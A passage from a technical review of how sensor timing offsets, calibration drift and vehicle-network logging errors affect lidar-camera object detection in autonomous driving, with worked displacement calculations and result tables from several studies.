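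To find the best delays, the team recorded a car, a cyclist and a pedestrian at several delay settings and measured the share of each one's lidar points that fell inside its outline in the image. They chose 30, 50 and 65 milliseconds for the left, middle and right cameras, but the evidence for these exact values is weak. For a pedestrian 30 to 50 meters from the left camera, the share fell from 58 percent at a delay of 25 milliseconds to 25 percent at 35 milliseconds. A pedestrian walks only about 1.5 centimeters in the 10-millisecond difference, so timing can't explain the drop. The team recorded each setting separately, and differences between the recordings probably account for most of it.

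Triggering also can't remove every offset. A camera takes its picture at one instant, while a lidar that makes 20 sweeps a second takes about 10 milliseconds to cross a 70-degree view. Points at the edges of the picture are therefore about 5 milliseconds early or late, or about 10 milliseconds for a lidar that makes 10 sweeps a second. An object in the overlap between two cameras appears in two pictures taken at different moments but has only one set of lidar points. Triggering also doesn't correct delays after capture.

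Li and colleagues measured the mismatch between lidar and camera that remains after good synchronization. They projected labeled 3D boxes onto camera images and compared them with 2D boxes that people had drawn on the same images. When they paired each lidar sweep with the image whose timestamp was closest, 39 percent of the projected boxes had an overlap of at least one half (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover). The share rose to 59 percent when they calculated when the beam hit each object, picked the image nearest to that time, and moved the object's points to match. The centers of the boxes were still 50 pixels apart on average, down from 62, so timing was not the only source of error. The test used a single clip recorded in good weather.

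### How far objects move during an offset

For an object moving relative to the vehicle,

displacement = relative speed × time offset

A car with a relative speed of 15 meters per second moves 0.75 meters in 50 milliseconds. If a detector puts the box where the late sensor recorded the car, the box is outside the nuScenes benchmark's 0.5-meter matching distance but within its 1-meter one.

When the vehicle turns, everything around it appears to swing the other way, including parked cars and buildings. The displacement is then

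displacement = distance to the object × turning rate × time offset

with the turning rate in radians per second. A car that takes a corner with a 10-meter radius at 19 kilometers per hour turns at 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians, per second. In 50 milliseconds it turns 1.5 degrees, which shifts an object 40 meters away by about 1 meter.

| Situation | 5 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
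| Pedestrian, 1.5 m/s | under 1 cm | 8 cm | 15 cm | 0.75 m |
| Cyclist, 5 m/s | 3 cm | 25 cm | 0.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Car, 15 m/s | 8 cm | 0.75 m | 1.5 m | 7.5 m |
| Any object 40 m away, vehicle turning at 30° per second | 10 cm | 1.0 m | 2.1 m | 10 m |

The effect of a timing offset also depends on the direction of movement. A car driving straight away from the camera stays at almost the same place in the image, so the offset mainly causes an error in its measured distance. A cyclist crossing the road shifts sideways, so some of the cyclist's lidar points line up with the background in the image.

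*The Syncline Model* (Jellum, Bryne and colleagues, 2022) uses the same relationship to determine how accurate synchronization must be. A sensor's noise is fixed, while the position error from a timing offset grows with relative speed. The nuScenes lidar is accurate to about 2 centimeters, and at a relative speed of 15 meters per second, an offset of 1.3 milliseconds adds an error of about the same size. Much tighter synchronization would help little at that speed.

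### Distortion within one sweep or one image

Timing offsets also occur within a single lidar sweep, because a spinning lidar records its points one after another. Li and colleagues calculate that a sweep of 0.1 seconds distorts the scene by up to 2 meters at 72 kilometers per hour. The mismatch is largest where the sweep begins and ends, because the beam scans that direction twice, a full rotation apart. A wall there can appear to have a step in it.

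Other vehicles' movement distorts the sweep too, though usually less. Seen from 10 meters to the side, a car 4.5 meters long spans about 25 degrees, which a lidar making 20 sweeps a second crosses in 3.5 milliseconds. If the car is moving at 15 meters per second, it appears about 5 centimeters too long or too short. The problem grows when a vehicle carries several lidars. If two of them scan the same truck 50 milliseconds apart while it drives at 30 meters per second, the merged point cloud contains two copies of the truck 1.5 meters apart. *HiMo* (Zhang, Khoche and colleagues, 2025) reports this distortion in public datasets and found it stronger on highways and with several lidars, a common setup on heavy vehicles. The distortion can also lead annotators to put a box in the wrong place.

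Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row. On Zoox's cameras each row starts 25 microseconds after the one above, so 1,000 rows take 25 milliseconds. If the vehicle turns at 30 degrees per second, the view rotates 0.75 degrees between the top row and the bottom row. In an image the size of those in nuScenes, a vertical lamp post would lean about 15 pixels. The nuScenes cameras have a global shutter, which captures all rows at once, so tests on nuScenes do not include this effect.

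### What ego-motion compensation repairs

Ego-motion compensation brings every point of a sweep to one reference time in four steps:

1. The lidar stamps each point with the time of its measurement.
2. Software estimates the vehicle's position and heading at that time and at the reference time. *NM-LIO* (2026), for example, starts from the last known state and uses accelerometer and gyroscope readings to calculate how the vehicle moved up to each point's time.
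3. The software converts the point from the lidar's coordinates to the vehicle's, using the stored calibration.
4. It moves the point by the difference between the two vehicle positions.

Written as a formula that reads from right to left, like the lidar-to-camera conversion, steps 3 and 4 are

corrected point = T(car at reference time ← car at point time) × T(car ← lidar) × point

The reference time is a convention that varies between papers. *NM-LIO* uses the last point of the sweep, Li and colleagues use the first, and Fan and colleagues use the moment the camera takes its picture. If software uses the wrong convention, the whole scene shifts by up to the distance the vehicle travels during one sweep.

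Compensation uses only the vehicle's own movement, so it is correct only for stationary objects. For a moving object, the remaining error is the object's speed over the ground multiplied by the timing offset. Suppose the vehicle drives at 15 meters per second and the lidar data is 50 milliseconds old. A parked car ahead starts with an error of 0.75 meters, and compensation removes it. A car ahead that is also driving at 15 meters per second has kept its distance, so its points were already right, and compensation moves them 0.75 meters too close. An oncoming car at the same speed starts with an error of 1.5 meters, and compensation halves it.

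*Lidar with Velocity* (2021) points out that correcting the positions of moving objects requires an estimate of their velocity. The estimate can be rough, because the position error it leaves is the velocity error multiplied by a short time. PointPillars with ten sweeps has an average speed error of 0.30 meters per second, which leaves a position error of 1.5 centimeters over 50 milliseconds and 15 centimeters over half a second.

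Compensation also depends on good motion estimates. Engineers often filter these estimates to reduce noise, but *Correcting Motion Distortion for LIDAR HD-Map Localization* (2023) notes that the filter adds a lag. Because of this lag, the software applies the correction to the wrong part of the sweep when the vehicle brakes hard.

### A controlled test on nuScenes

*AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of how a timing offset affects detection. Wang and colleagues tested two detectors that fuse cameras and lidar. UniBEV uses a shared bird's-eye-view grid, while CMT, like SparseLIF, works from a list of candidate objects. Because the nuScenes team had discarded badly synchronized scenes, Wang and colleagues created offsets by replacing one sensor's current data with older data from the same scene, while keeping the labels at the current time.

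They also built a module, AsyncBEV, that corrects for the movement of other objects. It compares the camera and lidar features on a bird's-eye-view grid and predicts a velocity for each cell. It then multiplies that velocity by the known time offset and shifts the late sensor's features by the result, in addition to the usual ego-motion compensation. During training, they varied the offset at random between 0 and 0.5 seconds and trained the module on the true movements of the labeled boxes.

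The table gives CMT's NDS, out of 100, when the lidar data is late. Moving objects are those faster than 0.2 meters per second.

| Version of CMT | All, 0 s | All, 0.25 s | All, 0.5 s | Moving, 0 s | Moving, 0.25 s | Moving, 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.9 | 49.6 | 43.2 | 47.5 | 32.2 | 26.1 |
| Ego-motion compensation | 72.9 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 47.5 | 34.5 | 26.8 |
| Further training on late data | 71.5 | 70.2 | 67.6 | 45.8 | 44.9 | 41.5 |
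| Method of Fan and colleagues | 70.6 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 43.5 | 43.9 | 37.9 |
| AsyncBEV | 72.5 | 71.5 | 70.0 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 43.4 |
| AsyncBEV, rest of detector unchanged | 73.0 | 71.4 | 68.7 | 47.7 | 45.0 | 39.6 |

Lidar data half a second old cut the score from 72.9 to 43.2. Ego-motion compensation recovered 20 of the 30 lost points, almost all of them on stationary objects, whose score rose from 44.2 to 67.5. The score for moving objects rose by less than one point. A car moving at 10 meters per second covers 5 meters in half a second, more than the largest matching distance. Without correction, the mAP for moving objects fell from 36.8 to 9.0. It was 11.9 with compensation and 32.3 with AsyncBEV.

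The moving-object scores are low even without an offset, probably because the team grouped both real and predicted boxes by speed. A parked car with a predicted speed of 0.3 meters per second therefore counts as a false detection of a moving object.

Half a second is a long offset for a car, and Wang and colleagues call it a worst case. But short offsets also lowered detection scores. Uncorrected CMT with lidar data 50 milliseconds (one sweep) old scored lower than CMT with AsyncBEV and lidar data half a second old (70.0). The one-sweep offset therefore lowered uncorrected CMT's score by at least 2.9 points.

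Further training on late data without compensation lowered scores on synchronized data by 1.4 points for CMT and 6.5 for UniBEV. AsyncBEV reduced these losses to 0.4 and 1.0 points. Training only the AsyncBEV module and leaving the rest of the detector unchanged eliminated the loss, because when the offset is zero, any predicted velocity gives a shift of zero and the module leaves the features alone. However, this version scored lower on moving objects when the lidar was late, 39.6 instead of 43.4 at half a second.

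Late camera images did much less harm than late lidar data. With images half a second old, CMT scored 67.5 without correction and 72.3 with AsyncBEV. CMT scored 68.1 on lidar alone, so uncorrected late images were slightly worse than none. Uncorrected late lidar data was also worse than none, with a score of 43.2 against 44.7 for cameras alone. Ego-motion compensation raised the 43.2 to 63.3, so a system that discards late lidar data gives up most of the data's value.

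The experiment assumes that the software knows the offset exactly and that one of the two sensors is always on time. It also treats all six cameras as one sensor. A wrong timestamp would cause errors in both AsyncBEV and ego-motion compensation.

### Stale camera images at Zoox

Fan and colleagues studied smaller delays on recordings from Zoox's fleet. Their detector looks for objects in one camera's view at a time and adds lidar and radar points, after moving those points to the time of the picture. They gave the network the time between each point's measurement and the picture, and added 1.25 percent more training data in which one sensor is up to 100 milliseconds out of step.

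The table shows F1 scores. Both detectors received the time of each point, and only one of them trained on late data.

| Training and test | Cars | Cyclists and motorcyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronized training, synchronized test | 52.8 | 32.1 | 28.2 |
| Synchronized training, images 100 ms late | 36.6 | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| Synchronized training, images ignored | 52.9 | 30.9 | 30.1 |
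| Some late training data, synchronized test | 52.4 | 30.8 | 28.5 |
| Some late training data, images 100 ms late | 52.1 | 32.1 | 26.8 |

When the images were late, the detector trained only on synchronized data found 6 percent of pedestrians, down from 38 percent. Displacement is unlikely to explain this, because a pedestrian walks only about 15 centimeters in 100 milliseconds and the software had already compensated for the vehicle's motion. The same detector also did well without using the images. The extra time input is a more likely cause, because its values were larger than any in the training data, and unfamiliar inputs can disrupt a network. If so, part of the loss comes from this detector's design, and a network without the time input might lose less.

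Training with the small share of late data removed nearly all of the loss and barely lowered scores on synchronized data. A share of around 20 percent made scores worse in both conditions. This probably explains why the method lowered CMT's score by 2.3 points in the *AsyncBEV* tests, where the whole training set had offsets of up to half a second. Fan and colleagues recommend using late data up to a limit, such as 150 milliseconds, and ignoring the sensor beyond that.

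### Why one late lidar frame can cost 88 percent

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, report much larger losses. When lidar data was one frame late on KITTI, the average precision of the detector MVXNet fell from 84.1 to 9.7 for cars, from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians, and from 73.2 to 32.9 for cyclists. On nuScenes, the same delay cut BEVFusion's average precision for cars from 88.8 to 30.5.

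Much of the difference between the datasets comes from the scoring rule. For cars, KITTI usually requires the predicted and true 3D boxes to overlap by at least 70 percent. For a car 3.9 meters long and 1.6 meters wide, a box fails once it is 0.69 meters off lengthwise or 0.28 meters off sideways. The KITTI lidar makes about 10 sweeps a second, so a timing error of one frame is 100 milliseconds, which is enough to fail a box lengthwise at a relative speed of 25 kilometers per hour. Without compensation for the recording vehicle's own motion, boxes for parked cars also fail when the vehicle drives at that speed. On nuScenes, a box 0.69 meters off still passes at three of the four matching distances.

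The length of a frame also differs. On nuScenes, a frame could mean a 50-millisecond sweep or a labeled keyframe of half a second. The results fit half a second better. Wang and colleagues found that uncorrected CMT lost 49 percent of its mAP when lidar data arrived a quarter of a second late and 65 percent when it arrived half a second late. BEVFusion's loss also hardly grew when the delay increased beyond one frame, which makes sense if a one-frame delay had already shifted most cars out of matching range. With 50-millisecond frames, the loss should have kept growing.

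The 88.5 percent figure therefore measures one older detector under a strict matching rule. It doesn't show that a modern detector would miss almost all cars when a sweep arrives late, especially if the vehicle compensates for its own motion.

Delaying the camera by one frame barely changed MVXNet's scores but lowered BEVFusion's average precision for cars by 7.4 percent. Several other studies also found that late images harm detection less than late lidar data does, including *Sync or Sink?* (Kuhse, Holscher and colleagues, 2024) and a comparison of four fusion algorithms (Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2025). A fused detector gets an object's position mainly from the lidar, which measures distance directly, while the camera contributes more to identifying the object.

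Tracking, which links detections of the same object over time, can depend more on the camera than on lidar. In the tests by Shahriar and colleagues, one tracker's accuracy for cars fell by 73 percent when the images were three frames late. *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (2023) found the opposite, with tracking systems losing 10 to 20 percent from late camera images and more from late lidar data. Which delay does more harm seems to depend on which sensor the tracker uses to recognize an object from one frame to the next.

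The evidence on which fusion design copes best with delays is also mixed. Finkenzeller and colleagues found that early fusion, which combines the sensors' data before most of the processing, resisted them best. Fan and colleagues argue that such designs are particularly sensitive to delays, and MVXNet, which lost 88.5 percent, is one of them. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and then matches the resulting boxes, so a delay cannot corrupt the detections themselves. However, *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) warns that poor synchronization can cause late fusion to match the wrong detections. A late box for one car may lie closer to the car behind it, and the software would then merge the two vehicles into one.

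## What does a shifted or turned sensor do to detection?

A timing error misplaces objects only when they or the vehicle are moving. A calibration error also misplaces parked cars and walls, even while the vehicle stands still, and it lasts until somebody corrects the stored calibration values. The two are easy to confuse because an image that arrives late while the vehicle is turning looks much like one from a rotated camera.

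### From a lidar point to a pixel

Intrinsic calibration describes a sensor's own geometry. For a camera, it includes the focal length and the principal point, which is the pixel where the lens's axis meets the image. For a lidar, it includes the angle at which each laser points. Extrinsic calibration describes the sensor's position and direction on the vehicle or relative to another sensor.

If a lidar and a camera measure at the same moment, a lidar point p appears in the image at a position that Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NCGR*, write as

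u = K × (R × p + t)

pixel = (u_x ÷ u_z, u_y ÷ u_z)

The rotation R and the translation t, which make up the extrinsic calibration, convert the point into the camera's coordinates, which run right, down and forward. K holds the intrinsic values and applies them by multiplying by the focal length and adding the principal point. Dividing by the forward distance u_z makes distant objects appear smaller in the image.

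A camera with a 70-degree horizontal field of view and an image 1,600 pixels wide has a focal length of about 1,140 pixels. A cyclist 20 meters ahead and 2 meters to the right appears 1,140 × 2 ÷ 20 = 114 pixels right of the image center. If the camera has turned by half a degree and the software still uses the old rotation matrix R, the cyclist's lidar points land about 10 pixels away from the cyclist in the image.

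### Why calibration drifts

Engineers usually measure calibration in a workshop with printed targets, and the software then treats the values as constant. But the sensors shift slightly afterward. *MambaFusion* (2026) lists thermal expansion, vibration and stress in the mountings as causes of drift. *CalibSwitch* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) adds installation differences and sensor replacement. A bump in a parking lot or a repair that removes and refits a bumper can also turn a sensor.

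If one end of a 10-centimeter bracket shifts by only 0.9 millimeters, the sensor turns by about half a degree. *MambaFusion* cites earlier work to support half a degree as a realistic amount of drift in the field. Most experiments add much larger errors to well-calibrated recordings, so the largest detection losses they report are more representative of a badly knocked or wrongly fitted sensor than of ordinary wear.

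### How far objects shift

When a sensor has turned sideways by some angle, an object appears to one side of its true position by

sideways error = distance × tan(angle)

A sensor turned by half a degree misplaces a point 50 meters away by about 0.44 meters (50 × 0.0087 radians). If the sensor has moved without turning, every point shifts by the same amount, whatever its distance.

| Error | 10 m away | 20 m away | 50 m away | 100 m away |
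|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned by 0.1° | 2 cm | 3 cm | 9 cm | 17 cm |
| Turned by 0.5° | 9 cm | 17 cm | 0.44 m | 0.87 m |
| Turned by 1° | 17 cm | 35 cm | 0.87 m | 1.75 m |
| Turned by 3° | 0.52 m | 1.05 m | 2.6 m | 5.2 m |
| Moved 5 cm sideways | 5 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm |

*FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) gives the example of a highway, where a turned lidar can make a vehicle 100 meters ahead appear to be in the neighboring lane when it is in the car's own, or the reverse. A 2-degree error is enough, since it shifts the vehicle's measured position by 3.5 meters, about the width of a lane. This can happen even if the lidar and camera are perfectly aligned with each other, because both can be misaligned with the car.

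Turning a sensor by half a degree moves all lidar points near the center of the image by about 10 pixels, whatever their distance. A pedestrian half a meter wide is 29 pixels across at 20 meters but only 11 at 50 meters, where nearly all of its points would miss it. Shifting the sensor by 5 centimeters moves points by 11 pixels at 5 meters and by 1 pixel at 50, so it matters mainly for close objects.

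A camera that has tilted up or down can also cause errors in estimated distance. From a camera 1.5 meters above a flat road, the feet of a pedestrian 50 meters away lie 1.7 degrees below the horizon. If the stored camera angle is wrong by half a degree, the calculated distance is 71 or 39 meters, depending on the direction of the error. Camera-only detectors also use other distance cues, such as apparent size.

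### Losses in camera-only detectors

Pan and colleagues measured how camera calibration errors affect three camera-only detectors on nuScenes. They changed the stored extrinsic calibration of the five cameras other than the front one and left the images unchanged. "Random" errors change with every sample, and the rotation about each of the three axes can take any value up to the limit. "Fixed" errors are the same for every sample, with the rotation about each axis set at the limit. Both kinds include position errors of up to 10 centimeters per axis. The table gives NDS out of 100.

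| Limit per axis | BEVFormer, random | CAPE, random | NCGR, random | BEVFormer, fixed | CAPE, fixed | NCGR, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 51.8 | 54.3 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| 3° | 47.2 | 49.7 | 49.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 |
| 6° | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.6 | 32.8 | 38.2 | 39.2 |
| 9° | 34.1 | 39.1 | 42.4 | 25.4 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| 12° | 30.2 | 35.6 | 40.9 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 35.4 |
| 15° | 28.0 | 33.2 | 39.7 | 24.1 | 28.7 | 33.7 |

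Real drift is closer to the fixed errors, because a loose camera stays turned from one image to the next. But rotations of 3 degrees on each of three axes combine into a turn of about 5 degrees, about ten times the half degree that *MambaFusion* calls realistic.

NDS again understates the damage at large angles. Fixed errors of 15 degrees cut BEVFormer's mAP from 41.7 to 3.1, so it found almost nothing, yet its NDS was still 24.1. Averaging over all directions also hides damage in a single direction. A fixed error of 3 degrees in the front camera alone lowered BEVFormer's NDS by less than 4 points, although that camera covers the road ahead.

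### Fixed geometry and learned correspondence

BEVFormer starts from a bird's-eye-view grid. For each cell, it takes points at four heights, projects them into the images with the stored calibration, and collects image features from a small area around each projected point. At 15 degrees, the random errors moved the projected points by an average of 255 pixels, so the model searched the wrong part of the image.

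CAPE relies less on exact extrinsics because it encodes positions in each camera's own coordinates. This made little difference with random errors of up to 3 degrees, where CAPE and BEVFormer both kept about 91 percent of their clean scores. With fixed errors of 6 degrees, CAPE kept 70 percent and BEVFormer kept 63 percent.

NCGR is BEVFormer with an added correction step. For each grid cell and camera, a small network predicts how far to move the projected point before the local search begins. Pan and colleagues trained NCGR with calibration errors of up to 15 degrees in 70 percent of the samples. With the correction switched off, its NDS under random 15-degree errors fell from 39.7 to 34.3, still well above BEVFormer's 28.0. More than half of the gain therefore probably comes from training on wrong calibrations. The correction was small, and only the last of the network's six layers clearly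 moved the projected points closer to their true places, from 255 pixels away to 244.

Some models do without extrinsics. *MapLightning* (2026) builds a map of lane lines and road edges from camera images and learns how image positions correspond to places on the road. In its test on nuScenes, the largest rotation errors reduced the mAP of a model with fixed projection from 26.7 to 12.8, and the largest position errors reduced it to 7.5. *MapLightning* stayed at 35.3 throughout.

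That result was certain in advance, because the test altered numbers that *MapLightning* never uses. The test shows that wrong stored values can't hurt such a model, but not whether the model still works when a camera has physically moved. When a real camera turns, the picture changes. A model that has learned where the road appears from one mounting position may then draw the lane lines in the wrong place, and it has no calibration that an engineer could update. Testing for this would require recordings from turned cameras.

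### Losses in fused detectors

A fused detector also gets position from lidar, which limits the damage from a turned camera. Zhang and colleagues ran BEVFusion on nuScenes with several versions of the camera calibration and changed nothing else in the detector.

| Camera calibration supplied to BEVFusion | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 68.4 | 71.2 |
| Nominal values for the vehicle's sensor layout | 68.1 | 71.0 |
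| Estimated from images and lidar, 5.9° and 25 cm off on average | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| None (camera and lidar treated as having the same position and direction) | 61.8 | 67.3 |
| Lidar only, for comparison | 62.2 | 67.6 |

Even a meaningless calibration lowered mAP by only 6.5 points, which left the detector slightly worse than with no cameras. Other designs are more sensitive to calibration errors. The detector in *MambaFusion* lost 3.3 percent of its clean score when the cameras turned by half a degree. A module that learns to align the two sensors' features cut that loss to 1.9 percent, and at 2 degrees it raised NDS by 6.5 points.

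A turned lidar harms detection far more than turned cameras do. In *FlowCalib*, Tahiraj and colleagues tested four fused detectors with either the lidar turned 3 degrees one way or the cameras turned 3 degrees the other way. The misalignment between the sensors is the same in both cases, but scores dropped substantially only when the lidar was turned. As with late sweeps, this is because these detectors rely on the lidar for position.

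### Noticing the error and recalibrating

Detectors that tolerate calibration errors are still less accurate than well-calibrated ones. The other remedy is to find the error and correct the stored calibration values while the vehicle is in use.

*Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) treats the first step, detecting miscalibration, as a yes-or-no question. The software projects the lidar points into the image using the stored calibration. One small network processes the image and another processes the projected points. Training makes the two outputs similar when the calibration is right and different when it is wrong, and a classifier then decides which is the case. On KITTI, the method was 99 percent accurate for rotations between 0.5 and 1 degree and raised no false alarms. It took 27 milliseconds per frame on a data-center processor, compared with 97 and 161 for two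 earlier methods.

Cars are correctly calibrated most of the time, so even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms. The test sequence had 4,541 frames. Even if all of them had been correctly calibrated and none had raised an alarm, the true rate could still be about one false alarm every 1,500 frames, or one every two and a half minutes at ten frames a second. A vehicle could reduce this rate by requiring the same result over many frames. The training also skipped calibration errors between 0.3 and 0.5 degrees, a range that includes much plausible drift.

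*BEVCALIB* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates the calibration correction from one image and one lidar sweep. It places features from both on a shared bird's-eye-view grid, using the current calibration as a first guess. The network selects the grid cells that the camera's view covers and predicts the rotation and shift that would align the two sensors. The starting errors were as large as 20 degrees and 1.5 meters.

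| Dataset | Remaining position error | Remaining angle error | Sideways error at 50 m from the angle alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2.4 cm | 0.08° | 7 cm |
| nuScenes | 6.0 cm | 0.3° | 26 cm |
| The team's own recordings, with varied sensor positions | 38 cm | 2.5° | 2.2 m |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor result on their own recordings to the varied sensor positions. KITTI has nearly the same sensor layout in every recording, so a network might partly memorize the correct calibration. Recalibration is most useful when a sensor has moved to a position the network has not seen, but the evidence for it is weakest in that case. If the true drift is half a degree, a method with a typical error of 2.5 degrees makes the calibration error five times larger.

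Published results for older methods may also be hard to repeat. RegNet's original paper reported errors of 10.7 centimeters and 0.5 degrees on KITTI. Yuan and colleagues ran an unofficial version and got errors of 145 centimeters and 18.7 degrees, though flaws in that version may explain the difference.

Similar methods exist for radar. *RLCNet* (2025) calibrates lidar, radar and camera together, with average errors below 0.25 degrees and 1.5 centimeters, and averages its estimates over time before updating the stored values. *RC-AutoCalib* (2025) corrected randomly wrong radar-camera calibrations, and a detector using the corrected values had an mAP only 0.27 percent lower than with the true values.

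### When the correction is wrong

Comparing two sensors can reveal that they disagree, but not which one has moved. Many recalibration methods always adjust the lidar data, so if the camera has turned, they turn the lidar points to match it. Fused detectors mostly tolerate a turned camera but not turned lidar points, so this correction replaces the original fault with a more harmful one.

*FlowCalib* checks the lidar alone for rotation. When a car drives straight ahead, stationary objects should move straight back in the lidar's data. If the lidar has turned by 1 degree, they also drift sideways by about 9 centimeters for every 5 meters driven. A network learns to recognize this drift. The experiment used human labels to remove moving objects, and a car on the road does not have those labels.

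Intrinsic errors cause a similar mix-up. A principal point that is wrong by 10 pixels shifts the image center as a half-degree turn does, so recalibration may wrongly change an angle that was correct. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Accuracy*, found this effect inside lidars. They built six identical rigs, which were not for cars, and compared the estimated distance between camera and lidar with the distance in the machined design. The estimates were off by 7.6 millimeters on average, and by 3.0 after the team corrected the vertical angles of each lidar's lasers. Yet the fit between lidar and camera on the calibration target hardly changed, because the wrong extrinsic values had been compensating for the wrong laser angles. An error of a few millimeters matters little to a car, but the same compensation could hide a larger one.

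Ma and Yan (2026), in *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, tested what happens when software reuses its own corrections. They added known calibration errors to Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset, and ran a method that lines up jumps in lidar distance with edges in the camera image. When the added errors were mild, the correction raised the average angle error from 1.25 to 6.24 degrees. Leaves, shadows and road texture also produce edges, so in 93 percent of the mild cases they examined, the method found a wrong calibration that matched the image better than the true one.

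The team then fed the corrections into software that estimates the car's path step by step, so each error carries over into later positions. The average path error was 4.5 meters with the true calibration, 7.5 meters with the uncorrected drift, and 20.5 meters when the software accepted every correction.

Ma and Yan also tried accepting only corrections that were consistent across repeated runs and over time. No threshold was both safe and useful, so the final version rejected all 2,748 candidates and performed exactly as it would have without correction. For mild errors, the method's confidence score was no better than chance at identifying helpful corrections. It looked informative when they pooled mild and severe errors mainly because it was higher for severe ones.

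This was a simple edge-matching method, and a trained network such as BEVCalib may do much better. The study's easiest check, which would work for any calibration method, is to start from a correct calibration and see whether the method changes it. On nuScenes, the edge-matching method moved the correct calibration by 8 to 10 degrees in more than 90 percent of scenes.

In *CalibSwitch*, updating the calibration selectively worked better than updating it in every frame. When the software adopted a new estimate in every frame, 49 percent of the updates made the calibration worse, about what one would expect if the sensors mostly stay put and each noisy estimate replaces another. When images were dark or blurred and the sensors had not moved, constant updating gave a lower NDS (66.9) than keeping the first estimate (68.1). Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to decide when to update,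 based on the quality of the data and the history of earlier estimates. It accepted about 10 percent of the estimates, of which 0.5 percent made the calibration worse, and raised NDS in the main test from 69.2 to 70.1.

That test simulated movements of up to 15 degrees per axis and 1 meter. On a real road vehicle, the calibration the system maintained was still off by 3.8 degrees on average, so it could help after a badly fitted repair but could not correct a half-degree drift.

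## What goes wrong in data from the vehicle's controller network, and what do driving models learn from them?

Aligning measurements taken at different moments requires knowing how the car moved between them, as well as accurate calibration, and much of the information about that motion travels over the controller network. An error in these signals therefore misaligns lidar and camera data that were correct when recorded. Accurate signals can cause a different problem, because a driving model can learn to plan almost entirely from the car's own speed and make little use of its cameras.

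### How a measurement reaches the recording

Each message that a control unit broadcasts has an ID number, which identifies the message type, and up to 64 bits of data, which usually hold several signals. When two units start sending at the same moment, the message with the lower ID goes first and the other waits.

Ying and Conti (2019), in *TACAN*, describe two properties that matter to anyone recording this traffic. A message does not include the time of sending, and the control units do not synchronize their clocks. Each unit sends most of its messages at a fixed interval by its own clock. On a Chevrolet Camaro, all 89 message types were periodic, with intervals from 10 milliseconds to 5 seconds. The recording computer can note only the moment of arrival, which Ying and Conti model as

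arrival time = sending time ÷ (1 + S) + delay

The sending time is measured by the sender's clock, which runs fast by a fraction S. The delay includes transmission time, time spent waiting for other messages, and small random variations. Multiplying the message count by the nominal interval does not give the true sending times, because the clock error accumulates.

### Late timestamps and matching to images

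*Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) describes data recorded in winter around Waterloo, Ontario, with a Lincoln MKZ. The car's satellite receiver triggers eight cameras at the instant the lidar beam points straight ahead. The brake, steering, throttle and wheel-speed signals are not synchronized this way. A commercial kit decodes them from the controller network and sends them over USB to the main computer, which timestamps each one when it arrives.

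Pitropov and colleagues found that the intervals between messages during one drive had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 2.4 milliseconds, depending on the message type. But messages can arrive at regular intervals and still be late. A constant delay of 30 milliseconds would not change the intervals, and it would make the recorded speed 0.24 meters per second too high during braking at 8 meters per second squared. An engineer can estimate such a delay by finding the time shift that best aligns the speed signal with accelerometer data from a hard stop.

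A model usually needs one set of values per image, so somebody has to match the messages to the images. Pairing each image with the nearest message costs at most half the interval between messages. At the rates of the Canadian car, that is:

| Signal | Messages per second | Largest mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | 100 | 5 ms |
| Steering, brake, throttle | 50 | 10 ms |
| Gear | 20 | 25 ms |
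| Alerts about surrounding traffic | 5 | 100 ms |

Attaching each message to the nearest image introduces more error. At ten images a second, a message can be up to 50 milliseconds away from its image, and is 25 milliseconds away on average, however often the signal arrives. In 50 milliseconds, a car braking at 6 meters per second squared slows by 0.3 meters per second, which is 2 percent of its speed if it was traveling at 15 meters per second. On a tight corner, a 50-millisecond mismatch puts the heading off by 1.5 degrees, three times a realistic calibration drift.

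In nuScenes, each keyframe links to the nearest recorded vehicle position, according to the visualization company Foxglove. The dataset records positions more often than keyframes, which limits the timing mismatch. However, the controller-network data are in separate files for each scene, and users have to match them to the images themselves, so two teams can train on the same drive with slightly different speed values.

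### Missing, held and rounded values

In *ZTBus*, Widmer, Ritter and Onder (2023) found signs of logging failure in 17 percent of 2,046 recordings from two electric buses in Zurich. The recordings covered more than three and a half years, and none had a known logging fault at the start. They rejected 189 because one of three data sources was missing throughout, and 13 because the vehicle data had a gap of at least 10 seconds. Another 152 did not begin and end with the bus standing still, which suggested that the logger had started late or stopped early. Some of the failures came from the satellite receiver or the passenger counter, and the loggers were custom-built, so a commercial fleet might lose fewer recordings.

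A ten-second threshold misses short gaps, and software often hides these by repeating the last value. If the car brakes at 6 meters per second squared and the speed messages stop for half a second, the repeated value ends up 3 meters per second too high. Widmer and colleagues repeated the last value only for on-off signals, such as whether a door is open, and interpolated linearly between neighboring values for the rest. Interpolation needs the next value, which a moving car does not have yet. A network trained on interpolated recordings therefore gets smoother and more up-to-date speeds in training than on the road.

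Identical vehicles can also differ in whether they hold a sensor's last value. The Zurich buses were the same model, but when they stood still, the satellite sensor on one kept its last heading and the sensor on the other switched to zero, which means north. Neither file marks these headings as invalid. The wheel-speed sensors were also unreliable below about 1.5 meters per second, roughly walking pace, which covers much of the driving in a traffic jam or a parking lot.

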